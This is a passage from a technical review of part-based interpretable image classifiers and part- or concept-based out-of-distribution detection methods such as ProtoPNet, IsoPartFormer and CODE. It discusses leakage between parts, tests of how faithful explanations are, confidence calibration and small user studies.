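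Xu-Darme and colleagues also estimated how much of the image a score depends on by blackening pixels in order of importance until only a fifth of the score remained. For ProtoPNet's prototypes with a ResNet50, they had to blacken less than 2% of the image, the area of a square 32 pixels wide. For ProtoTree, and for ProtoPNet with VGG19, they had to blacken about 7%, or a square 59 pixels wide. The right patch size therefore depends on both the model and the backbone, and one fixed size will be wrong for some of them.

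Even with the more faithful visualization method, 17% of ProtoPNet's test patches lay almost entirely on the background for VGG19, compared with 8% for ResNet50. In those cases the network may really have used the background.

### Encoding each part alone

The most direct test for leakage is to show the network one part at a time. Tomczyk and colleagues did this, but only with transformers, where leakage is likely to be worse because every patch can draw information from every other patch. For each part in an explanation, they removed all other patches from the transformer's input and recomputed the part's features, keeping the rule for combining parts the same. They then retrained the last layers under these conditions to see how much accuracy the models could recover. The table shows accuracy on CUB-200-2011.

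| Model | Original | Parts encoded alone | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on a transformer | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |
| Sum-of-Parts | 80.5% | 75.5% | 87.9% |

All the models except Sum-of-Parts lost at least 32 points. Sum-of-Parts already processes its regions separately, but the regions overlap almost completely, so it does not explain a decision by distinct parts.

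The drop does not exactly measure how much of the decision came from leakage, and Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading it that way. A network trained on whole photographs may also fail on fragments simply because it has never seen any. In a control, the researchers cut the parts of the non-parametric prototype model into five compact pieces without regard to the model's own regions, and accuracy still fell to 64.3%. Removing patches does little harm in itself, since most of the models kept their accuracy when all the patches passed through together as one region.

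Retraining helps to separate the two explanations. PDiscoFormer recovered to within four points of its original accuracy, so its parts contain most of the information needed to identify the species, although the original model did not use the separate parts alone. ProtoViT recovered very little, partly because its regions cover only 16% of the image. The result also depends on the dataset. PDiscoFormer's accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.0% on flowers, but from 85.7% to 28.6% on dogs.

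### Removing and exchanging parts

A second test leaves the network unchanged and edits the photograph. Write $e_n(x)$ for the evidence that the model credits to part $n$ in image $x$. Let $x_{\text{only } n}$ be the image with all other parts removed, and $x_{\text{without } n}$ the image with only part $n$ removed. Tomczyk and colleagues compute

$$\text{conflation}=\frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{\text{only } n})-e_n(x)|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|},\qquad \text{retained evidence}=\frac{\sum_n |e_n(x_{\text{without } n})|}{\sum_n |e_n(x)|}$$

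Conflation and retained evidence should both be close to zero. When a part's pixels were replaced with the average colour, PDiscoFormer had a conflation of 43% and retained 66% of the evidence credited to that part. With blurred pixels, the retained evidence rose to 108%, though some of it can be genuine because a blurred part keeps its colours.

IsoPartFormer passes each part through the transformer separately. It also encodes each pair of parts together and credits the result to the pair. The class score is the exact sum of the part and pair terms. This design makes the model's conflation zero by construction. The model retains 6% of its evidence, which comes from the filled-in pixels.

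The contributions the model assigns to parts also predict the effect of removing a part. Tomczyk and colleagues removed a part's patches from the input and kept the outlines of the remaining parts fixed. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. When they replaced the pixels instead and let the model find the parts again, the correlation fell to 0.62, because the edit also affects the method that locates the bird. The guarantee applies to the classifier once the parts are given, but not to the step that finds them. When the model had to find the parts again, a new background changed the prediction for 21.5% of the images.

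Swapping parts shows the effect of leakage most clearly. Tomczyk and colleagues replaced one part of a bird with the same part from a similar species and checked which species the new part supported. In IsoPartFormer, the new part supported the species it came from in 65% of the edits. In a version of the model with ordinary attention, it did so in only 11% and supported the species of the rest of the bird in 86%. An explanation from that version would attribute evidence to the new part that comes from elsewhere on the bird.

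Isolation reduces accuracy only slightly here. IsoPartFormer reached 91.9% on birds, compared with 92.6% for the version with ordinary attention and 92.1% for a plain classifier with the same backbone, which has over a billion parameters. With a transformer the same size as PDiscoFormer's, IsoPartFormer reached 90.7%. The larger model uses 3.5 times as much computation per image as a plain pass through its backbone, mostly to find the bird and its parts.

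Leakage between parts affects species recognition and also distorts predictions of attributes, such as the colour of a belly. According to Tomczyk and colleagues, Aniraj and colleagues found in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) that transformer features attributed to one part of an object also contain information from its other parts.

None of these percentages applies directly to a convolutional PDiscoNet or PARTICUL. Convolutional features depend mostly on nearby pixels, so they may leak less, but the test by Sacha and colleagues shows that they can also leak. The editing tests work on either kind of network. *FunnyBirds* improves these tests by using artificial birds with removable parts, so one can compare a part's claimed contribution with the effect of removing it without leaving a grey patch.

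### What people can do with an explanation

An explanation can pass these tests without being useful to the person reading it. Tomczyk and colleagues showed 33 people explanations from four models in two tasks. In the first, participants saw four explanations for the same bird, each arguing for a different species, and picked the one they thought was right. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the second, they saw a single explanation and judged whether the model's hidden prediction was correct. The table gives balanced accuracy for the second task, where guessing would score 50%. Grad-CAM, included for comparison, produces a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction, without dividing them into parts.

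| Explanation | Picked the true species | Picked the species the model predicted | Judged whether the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |

Participants shown PDiscoFormer's explanations did no better than chance at choosing the species. The explanations also made the model look more reliable than it was, since participants judged its predictions correct in 77% of the trials and spotted only 24% of the wrong ones. The heat map without parts worked best for judging whether a prediction was correct, the task that matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a classifier.

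The study is small, with 99 answers per method in each task. IsoPartFormer's lead over PDiscoFormer in picking the species had a p-value of 0.02, but its leads over the other two methods could easily be due to chance. Tomczyk and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons, and a simple correction for the three in this task would raise 0.02 to 0.06. Some of the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer may also be due to layout. Participants saw IsoPartFormer's parts next to an example of the predicted species, with percentages, while for PDiscoFormer they saw a part map and a heat map. A larger study is under way. The published evidence for the post-hoc methods is weaker still, since Bhusal and colleagues did not test FACE's concepts with people.

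### Tests to run before trusting an explanation

A few hundred random test images are enough for most of the following tests. They should include some that the classifier gets wrong.

1. **Check the sum.** Add up the contributions and the constant, and compare the total with the original class score. For a post-hoc method, also run the classifier on the reconstructed activations and compare all the class probabilities.
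2. **Remove the part.** Keep the part map from the original image, because a detector that runs again may move to another part. Fill the part with the average colour, then with noise. If most of its evidence remains, the evidence came from elsewhere.
3. **Remove everything else.** The part's score should stay about the same. If it changes, repeat the test with a margin of one or two grid positions around the part, since a convolutional network also responds to the artificial edge.
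4. **Remove every part but keep the outlines.** The shape and position of the parts can give away the class. With all parts filled in, IsoPartFormer was right for 0.7% of the birds, close to chance, and the version with ordinary attention for 37.5%.
5. **Exchange a part.** Paste in the same part from a similar class, in a similar pose. The part's own score should move towards the new class, and the scores of the other parts should hardly change.
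6. **Compare claims with effects.** Rank the parts by their claimed contributions and by how much removing each one changes the class score. Then do the same with the parts ranked by size. An explanation that predicts the effects no better than size does is not telling you much about the decision.
7. **Scramble the classifier.** Replace the weights of the last layers with random ones. The explanation should change completely, as IsoPartFormer's did, when the rank correlation with the original contributions fell to zero. If it looks the same as before, it depends on the photograph and not on what the classifier has learned.
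8. **Try it on the people who will use it.** Ask them to spot wrong predictions with the explanation, with a plain heat map and with no explanation.

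## Noticing missing parts and unfamiliar images

A PARTICUL part map has a peak even when the part is hidden, so Xu-Darme and colleagues judge whether the part is visible by comparing the detector's highest raw score with its highest scores on the training images. Combining several detectors this way can also flag images of things the classifier was never trained on.

### A confidence score for each part

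After training, the method runs each detector over all training images and records its highest raw score in each, $H_i(x)$. It computes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of these scores and assumes that they follow a normal distribution. The confidence for a new image is the share of that distribution below the new score:

$$C_i(x) = \Phi\left(\frac{H_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

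Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose a leg detector's scores have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 5. A score of 20 is two standard deviations below the mean, which gives a confidence of 0.023, just above the 2% threshold that Xu-Darme and colleagues use in their example. A score of 19 gives 0.014, which is below the threshold, so the legs would count as not visible.

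The confidence measures where an image ranks among the training images, not the probability that the part is visible, so an ordinary photograph with clearly visible legs gets about 0.5.

To test the score, Xu-Darme and colleagues took the 2,080 photographs in CUB-200-2011 for which the annotators had marked the colour of the legs as not visible. The leg detector's highest scores were clearly lower on these photographs than on the training set as a whole. In several photographs where the detector's confidence was high, the legs were visible and the annotation was wrong. The detector can therefore help find annotation errors, and the true difference between visible and hidden legs is probably larger than the test suggests. But the paper shows only the two distributions and some examples. It does not report how many hidden legs, or how many visible ones, fall below the 2% threshold.

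### What the calibration assumes

Many of the training images used for calibration have no visible legs, which lowers the mean of the leg detector's scores and widens their distribution. Suppose the scores have a mean of 30 when the legs are visible and 20 when they are hidden, with a standard deviation of 3 in both cases. If 18% of the images have hidden legs, the combined scores have a mean of 28.2 and a standard deviation of 4.9. The table shows the effect on a 2% threshold.

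| Images used for calibration | Raw score at the threshold | Hidden legs flagged | Visible legs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18.2 | 27% | Almost none |
| Only those with visible legs | 23.8 | 90% | 2% |

Calibrating the same detector only on images that show the part more than triples the share of hidden legs it flags. It is therefore worth spending an hour marking which of a few hundred images show the part, and calibrating on those. Without marked images, one can fit two normal distributions to the scores and use the one with the higher mean, provided that the two groups of scores are far enough apart.

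The threshold also depends on assuming a normal distribution, and it lies far out in the tail, where a poor fit causes the most error. The highest of 196 scores need not be normally distributed, and a mixture of scores from visible and hidden parts usually is not. Ranking the new score among the recorded ones avoids the assumption. With 5,994 training images, the 2% threshold is then the 120th lowest score. However, this rule always flags 2% of the training images, so if 18% of them have hidden legs, it can find at most a ninth of those.

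False alarms add up when several detectors check the same object. With six independent detectors and a 2% threshold, about 11% of complete birds would have at least one part reported missing. Blur or poor light can also lower a score. If only the leg detector scores low, the legs are probably hidden, but if all the detectors score low, the picture may be bad or may not show a bird.

### Using parts to flag unfamiliar images

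A classifier trained on birds assigns a bird species to any photograph, even one of a teapot. Out-of-distribution detection flags images that differ from the training data. *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification* applies part detectors to this task with a method called CODE. It reasons that an image classified as a bird but lacking wings, tail or beak is probably unfamiliar.

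*Interpretable Out-Of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, an earlier version of the work, compares two designs. One shares its detectors across the whole dataset, as PARTICUL does, and the other has separate detectors for each class and consults only those of the predicted class. Both replace the normal distribution with a logistic function, which is faster to compute:

$$C_i(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(H_i(x)-\mu_i)/\sigma_i}}$$

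The confidence for an image is the average over the detectors. A threshold chosen for one formula can't be reused for the other, because a score two standard deviations below the mean gives 0.12 with this formula and 0.023 with the normal distribution.

The next table shows results with a ResNet50 and six detectors. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a random familiar image gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50. The baseline uses the classifier's highest class probability as its confidence. Caltech-101 is a collection of images of 101 kinds of object.

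| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Highest class probability | Six shared detectors | Six detectors per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 98.8 | 99.1 | 97.5 |
| Birds | Caltech-101 | 96.1 | 93.7 | 93.1 |
| Cars | Birds | 97.6 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Cars | Caltech-101 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 94.0 |
| Caltech-101 | Birds | 87.2 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Caltech-101 | Cars | 85.3 | 41.0 | 67.0 |

When the familiar images all show birds or all show cars, six shared detectors do about as well as the baseline and outperform over a thousand class-specific ones, probably because each shared detector learns from thousands of images instead of a few dozen. The shared detectors fail on the mixed collection, where their score of 41.0 means they were usually more confident about the unfamiliar cars than about the familiar images. Caltech-101 contains cars and birds, so this test is partly unfair to every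 method.

The good results are also for an easy task, telling cars from birds. Noticing a new bird species is harder, because a new species has all the parts that a familiar one has. Even a motorcycle activated some of the detectors trained on cars.

### How CODE combines and displays its detectors

CODE keeps the separate detectors for each class but no longer relies on the predicted class alone. It averages the detectors of each class $c$ to get a class confidence $C^{(c)}(x)$, then weights it by the classifier's probability for that class:

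$$C(x) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\; C^{(c)}(x)$$

Suppose the classifier gives a photograph an 80% probability of being a bus and 20% of being a lorry. The four bus detectors score 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, an average of 0.4, and the lorry detectors average 0.6. The confidence is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. This is close to the 0.5 typical of familiar images, even though one of the bus patterns seems to be missing.

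To explain the result, CODE checks each detector of the most probable class. If a detector scores above a threshold, such as 0.3, CODE highlights the pattern in the new photograph and shows a training image with the same pattern beside it. Otherwise it lists the pattern as absent. For the supposed bus, the explanation would show three matching patterns and list one as absent.

A missing pattern is weak evidence that an image is unfamiliar, because the display can also list patterns as absent in many familiar images. A confidence of 0.3 corresponds to a score only 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, about 20% of familiar images fall below that for any one detector, and with four independent detectors, 59% of familiar images would have at least one pattern listed as absent. The display also omits part of the calculation when the classifier is unsure.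 If two classes each have a probability of 50%, half of the confidence comes from detectors that the person never sees.

### Two evaluations with different answers

Xu-Darme and colleagues first compared CODE with 13 other methods on OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests. In the open-set tests, the unfamiliar images come from the same dataset as the training images, but from classes left out of training. In the near tests, they come from a different dataset that looks similar, and in the far tests they come from one that looks different. The table shows average AUROC.

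| Method | Open-set | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training images (KNN) | 85.5 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Highest class probability | 83.9 | 81.9 | 87.9 |
| CODE, four detectors per class | 75.1 | 80.0 | 86.8 |
| The same, most probable class only | 74.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |

CODE ranks tenth, eighth and tenth of the 14 methods, so the paper's phrase "on par with most state-of-the-art methods" is generous. It scores below the simple baseline in all three columns. Much of the gap in the open-set tests comes from handwritten digits, where CODE scored 74.7 and the baseline 96.2, perhaps because different digits share the same strokes. CODE beat the baseline on ImageNet's near test, 76.6 to 69.3. Weighting by class probabilities improved scores throughout, with the largest gain, seven points, on ImageNet's far test.

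Xu-Darme and colleagues designed the second evaluation themselves. They argue that the strength of a distortion is known, whereas the distance between two datasets is not. They blur, darken, rotate or add noise to the familiar test images in steps, and compute the average confidence at each step. The rank correlation between distortion and confidence is 1 if the average falls at every step. Across three datasets, CODE had the highest mean correlation, 0.75, followed by 0.69 for ViM, which combines the network's features with its class scores. The highest class probability averaged only 0.54, and on ImageNet it tended to rise as the images became noisier.

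This result supports a narrower claim than the AUROC figures do. It shows that CODE's average confidence usually falls as images become more distorted, which is useful for detecting a camera lens getting dirty over thousands of pictures. But rank correlation ignores the size of the change. An average that fell steadily from 0.500 to 0.499 would score a perfect 1, even if no threshold could separate sharp images from distorted ones.

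The behaviour also depends on the backbone. In the earlier version, detectors on a ResNet50 trained on birds became more confident as the photographs became blurrier (a correlation of about 0.95), when they should have become less confident. With VGG19 on the same birds, confidence fell. Anyone who wants to use such a score as a warning should first blur and darken some of their own images and check that the score drops.

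### Later methods that use parts or concepts

PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) builds the check for unfamiliar images into the classifier. It scores each class by weighting how strongly each learned prototype is present and adding up the results. The weights cannot be negative, so an image without relevant prototypes scores close to zero for every class, and the classifier can abstain. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar birds, PIP-Net wrongly accepted 1.1% of cars and 8.1% of cats and dogs. Unlike CODE, it requires training the whole network. Nauta and colleagues did not compare it with other detection methods on these images.

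A class can look normal in more than one way. Flamingos, for instance, may be flying or standing in water. CODE has only one mean and spread for each detector, whereas Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2024) describe each class by several typical patterns of channel use in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*. They measure how much each channel contributed to the prediction and fit a mixture of normal distributions to these contributions. A new image is suspicious if it is unlikely under the mixture, and the explanation lists the channels that contributed more or less than usual. In one unusual flamingo picture, red colour contributed 1.3% instead of the typical 4.3%, and water 4.3% instead of 2.3%. This is more informative than a list of present and absent patterns because it also shows when the classifier relies too much on the background.

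Two methods use sparse autoencoders to detect unfamiliar images. SAID, from *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026), trains one on each of several layers of a frozen classifier, then compares the directions active in a new image with the average for the predicted class. CAPS, from *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), is for medical images. It adds the predicted class's 20 most typical directions to the image's features and measures how much the class score rises. Adding concepts the image already contains should change the score little, so a large rise suggests the image is unfamiliar.

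*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, the method closest to part detection. A language model lists the parts of each class, and CLIP, a network that matches images with text, locates them. The method blurs everything outside a part before scoring it. Liu, Chang and colleagues tested CoOD on the hard case that the car and bird experiments leave out, treating half the species in each bird group as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar.

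The table compares each method with the best competitor in the same paper. Only the two figures within a row are comparable, because the images and networks differ between rows.

| Method and test | AUROC | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| CODE, near tests | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| CODE, far tests | 86.8 | 93.1 |
| SAID, ResNet-50, eight datasets | 89.6 | 89.3 |
| SAID, transformer, eight datasets | 92.4 | 89.4 |
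| CAPS, endoscopy | 79.6 | 84.1 |
| CAPS, retinal scans | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| CAPS, tissue samples | 95.3 | 94.7 |
| CoOD, unfamiliar bird species | 95.2 | 77.8 |

Unlike CODE, the later methods mostly match or beat their competitors. But on a convolutional network SAID's lead is negligible, and on the hardest of its eight datasets it scored 64.3, while a method that just uses the highest class score reached 72.5. Chhetri and colleagues attribute the weak endoscopy result to the small training set, which had only 800 images per class.

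CoOD's lead is by far the largest on birds, but little of it comes from locating parts. A faster version that compares the part descriptions with the features of the whole image still reaches 92.1, while matching the whole image with class names alone gives 75.4. A single part gave most of the gain, and going from four parts to twelve lowered the score slightly. When Liu and colleagues replaced the language model's parts with clusters of image regions, which is closer to part discovery, the score on birds fell by only 2.4 points.

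CoOD can also detect familiar parts in the wrong arrangement, such as a handle inside a cup. It matches the parts to those in stored training images and checks whether one simple geometric transformation can line them up. On generated pictures of such objects, it scored 94.2, compared with 54.5 for matching with class names. CODE would probably fail to detect these rearrangements, since it uses each detector's highest score and ignores where it occurs. But the full version of CoOD processes only 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for the simple matching.

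### Whether the explanations help anyone

No user study has tested CODE's explanations. Xu-Darme and colleagues expected that showing the patterns would make people more willing to accept the method, but left the study to future work. Karmacharya and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.5, instead of people to name the concepts and then judge whether they fitted new images. GPT-5.5 judged that the concepts fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, but it was judging names it had produced itself.

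Chhetri and colleagues asked a clinical expert, who did not know which images were unfamiliar, to describe what groups of images sharing a concept had in common, for example the opening of the appendix. The expert also picked out the unfamiliar images and noted that these features were missing. This is the best evidence so far that such concepts mean something to a specialist, but it comes from one expert and from images chosen because the concept was nearly inactive in them. It does not show how often a clinician who sees the explanation would catch a wrong diagnosis.
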